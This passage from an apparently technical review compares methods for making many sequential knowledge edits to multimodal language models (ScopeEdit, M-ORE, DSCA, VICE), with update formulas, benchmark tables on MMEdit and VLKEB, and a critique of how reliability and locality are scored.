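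Pan and colleagues write that UniKE's advantage over the other methods grows with the number of edits. Its lead over MEND grows for reliability and text generality but shrinks for image generality (from 5.9 points after ten edits to 5.5 after twenty) and image locality (from 7.0 to 5.7). SERAC almost catches up with UniKE on both kinds of generality. Mixing questions and captions in one series of ten edits made little difference, with reliability at 90.7 for UniKE and 88.8 for MEND.

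### Editors built for a stream of edits

The newer methods try to stop edits from colliding in the first place. Li and colleagues' M-ORE (May 2026) changes the weights, but keeps a running record of the directions that earlier edits have used. ScopeEdit, from *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (July 2026), builds on it. In both, the basic update for edit $t$ is

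$$\Delta W_t = -\eta\, g_t\,(I + C_{t-1})^{-1}, \qquad C_{t-1} = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \sum_{x} k_s(x)\, k_s(x)^\top,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient, $\eta$ the step size, and $k_s(x)$ the vector that enters the edited matrix for an input $x$ at an earlier step $s$. The inputs $x$ are the edit itself and a small sample of unrelated material. Without $C_{t-1}$, this would be an ordinary fine-tuning step. If $C_{t-1}$ has the value 9 along some direction, the method shrinks the new step along it to a tenth, which leaves the earlier edits there largely intact.

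The full matrix would be too large to update after every edit, so both methods confine their changes to a small fixed set of directions, 512 per layer for LLaVA in ScopeEdit. Each edit therefore takes the same amount of computation, no matter how many came before it. ScopeEdit takes about 0.93 seconds per edit on LLaVA, compared with 1.43 for language-side fine-tuning. Both methods also keep separate records for the projector and the language layers, because picture vectors vary on a larger scale and would dominate a shared record.

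ScopeEdit splits each change to the language layers into two parts. A local part always applies. A shared part, meant to carry the edit over to other pictures and wordings, applies in proportion to a gate:

$$\gamma = \sigma\big(\beta(\cos(z_{text}, z_{image}) - \tau)\big) \cdot \frac{\min(\lVert z_{text} \rVert, \lVert z_{image} \rVert)}{\max(\lVert z_{text} \rVert, \lVert z_{image} \rVert)}.$$

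Here $z_{text}$ and $z_{image}$ are vectors representing the edit's question and picture, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the gate opens. The gate is near 1 when the two vectors point the same way and have similar lengths.

The gate operates only while the method writes the edit. Unlike SERAC's classifier, it doesn't check whether later questions are in scope, so it controls the edit's scope only indirectly.

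### ScopeEdit after 100 edits

These are ScopeEdit's scores on MMEdit after 100 edits. Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL are more recent than the models in most editing tests.

| Model and task | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-OPT, questions | 98.80 | 91.84 | 88.84 | 98.94 | 96.80 |
| BLIP2-OPT, captions | 93.01 | 91.75 | 85.48 | 97.63 | 97.17 |
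| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 92.52 | 96.05 | 84.18 | 98.69 | 91.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 95.42 | 94.66 | 86.35 | 98.42 | 92.26 |
| Qwen2-VL, captions | 92.11 | 91.40 | 77.96 | 89.37 | 86.11 |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 91.16 | 86.98 | 73.75 | 91.64 | 89.30 |

These scores are far above those of fine-tuning and MEND. Image generality has the lowest score in every row, and it is lowest on the two newer models, which ran with LLaVA's settings. On Qwen3-VL, M-ORE has higher reliability (93.89) and text generality (91.80), but its image generality is 65.38.

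It is unclear how much older edits contribute to these averages. As printed, the reliability formula tests edit $t$ with the weights just after that edit, so it would miss later forgetting. The locality formula compares the model with its state one edit earlier, so it would miss slow drift. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each edit lowers the probability of the original answer by half a percentage point. After 100 edits, that probability has fallen from 90 to 40 per cent and the model's answer has changed, yet the locality score for each edit is above 99.9. The published tables may use a different measure, because many of their locality scores after one edit are exact multiples of 1/19, which is consistent with counting unchanged tokens.

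The scores after one edit are also a poor baseline for judging decline. For captions on LLaVA, image generality is 94.12 for ScopeEdit, 88.24 for M-ORE and 76.47 for vision-side fine-tuning. As percentages, these are 16/17, 15/17 and 13/17, so they evidently come from a single caption of 17 tokens.

ScopeEdit's lead over M-ORE depends on which M-ORE scores one uses. For 100 question edits on LLaVA, the ScopeEdit paper reports an average over the five criteria of 92.57 for ScopeEdit and 90.10 for M-ORE. Li and colleagues had reported 93.07 for M-ORE on the same task, and their results varied by less than 0.1 across five random seeds.

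An experiment with captions on LLaVA tested the gate by keeping the shared part always fully on. This raised image generality after 100 edits from 86.49 to 89.84, but lowered text locality from 98.16 to 94.98 and image locality from 91.62 to 89.83. The gate therefore lowers image generality by about three points and raises locality by two to three. Merging the two parts into a single update had a much larger effect, lowering image generality to 78.39.

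### Portability after 100 edits

ScopeEdit's evaluation on VLKEB includes portability and follows the gap protocol, so it does test whether old edits survive. The table gives scores right after an edit and after 100 edits:

| Model and method | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Image locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-OPT, M-ORE | 98.70 → 73.03 | 91.41 → 74.83 | 91.26 → 70.33 | 12.23 → 9.15 | 36.01 → 35.24 |
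| BLIP2-OPT, ScopeEdit | 98.35 → 80.64 | 96.95 → 72.64 | 93.02 → 73.09 | 13.48 → 10.52 | 34.38 → 36.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5, M-ORE | 94.57 → 93.31 | 87.44 → 87.21 | 91.31 → 90.47 | 57.33 → 51.53 | 60.79 → 60.62 |
| LLaVA-1.5, ScopeEdit | 100.0 → 94.47 | 93.37 → 87.26 | 99.10 → 91.40 | 53.05 → 51.24 | 60.42 → 60.69 |

On LLaVA, ScopeEdit and SERAC keep most of their edits, while language-side fine-tuning falls to 72.27. On BLIP2-OPT, ScopeEdit loses 18 points of reliability and 24 points of text generality. SERAC still has higher reliability than ScopeEdit on both models.

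Image locality is the clearest weakness. ScopeEdit scores 96.80 for it on MMEdit's questions with BLIP2-OPT but only 10.52 on VLKEB's look-alike items, where MEND scored about 90 after a single edit. A high MMEdit score is therefore weak evidence that a model can still tell similar pictures apart after 100 edits.

Portability looks better, with ScopeEdit scoring 10 points above the unedited model on BLIP2-OPT after 100 edits and 20 points above it on LLaVA, where ScopeEdit comes close to IKE's single-edit score of 63.33. However, on BLIP2-OPT portability rises slightly while reliability falls by 18 points. If the gain came from using the new identity, it should shrink as the model forgets that identity. Part of the gain may come from something more general, such as practice in giving the short answers VLKEB expects. A tester could check this by asking the portability questions for edits the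 model never received.

### Keeping edits outside the weights

Another approach leaves the original weights alone and improves the retrieval that fails in SERAC. *DSCA* (Das and Jena, 2026) sorts the model's internal representations of image and text into clusters, one per concept, and attaches a small correction module to each. It compares a new input with the clusters first by picture alone, then by picture and text together, and only the matching modules change the representation. Das and Jena report 98 per cent success on single edits and over 95 per cent after 1,000 edits in sequence, ten times as many as in the tests above.

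They aim to keep edits apart by giving each concept its own set of directions. These directions are only approximately at right angles, so edits could still interfere with each other. The module for a new cluster also stays inactive until the cluster has collected a minimum number of samples, so it is unclear how the method would handle a single correction about something new to the model.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) adapts IKE to a series of edits. Its method, VICE, stores each edit in a memory with a summary of the image and worked examples. For a new question, an encoder based on CLIP uses both the picture and the wording to propose a stored edit, and a second check decides whether that edit applies. VICE has to find the relevant edit itself, which removes the reason for leaving IKE out of sequential tests. It could also separate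 two edits that share the question "Who is the actor featured in this image?" if the encoder can tell the actors apart.
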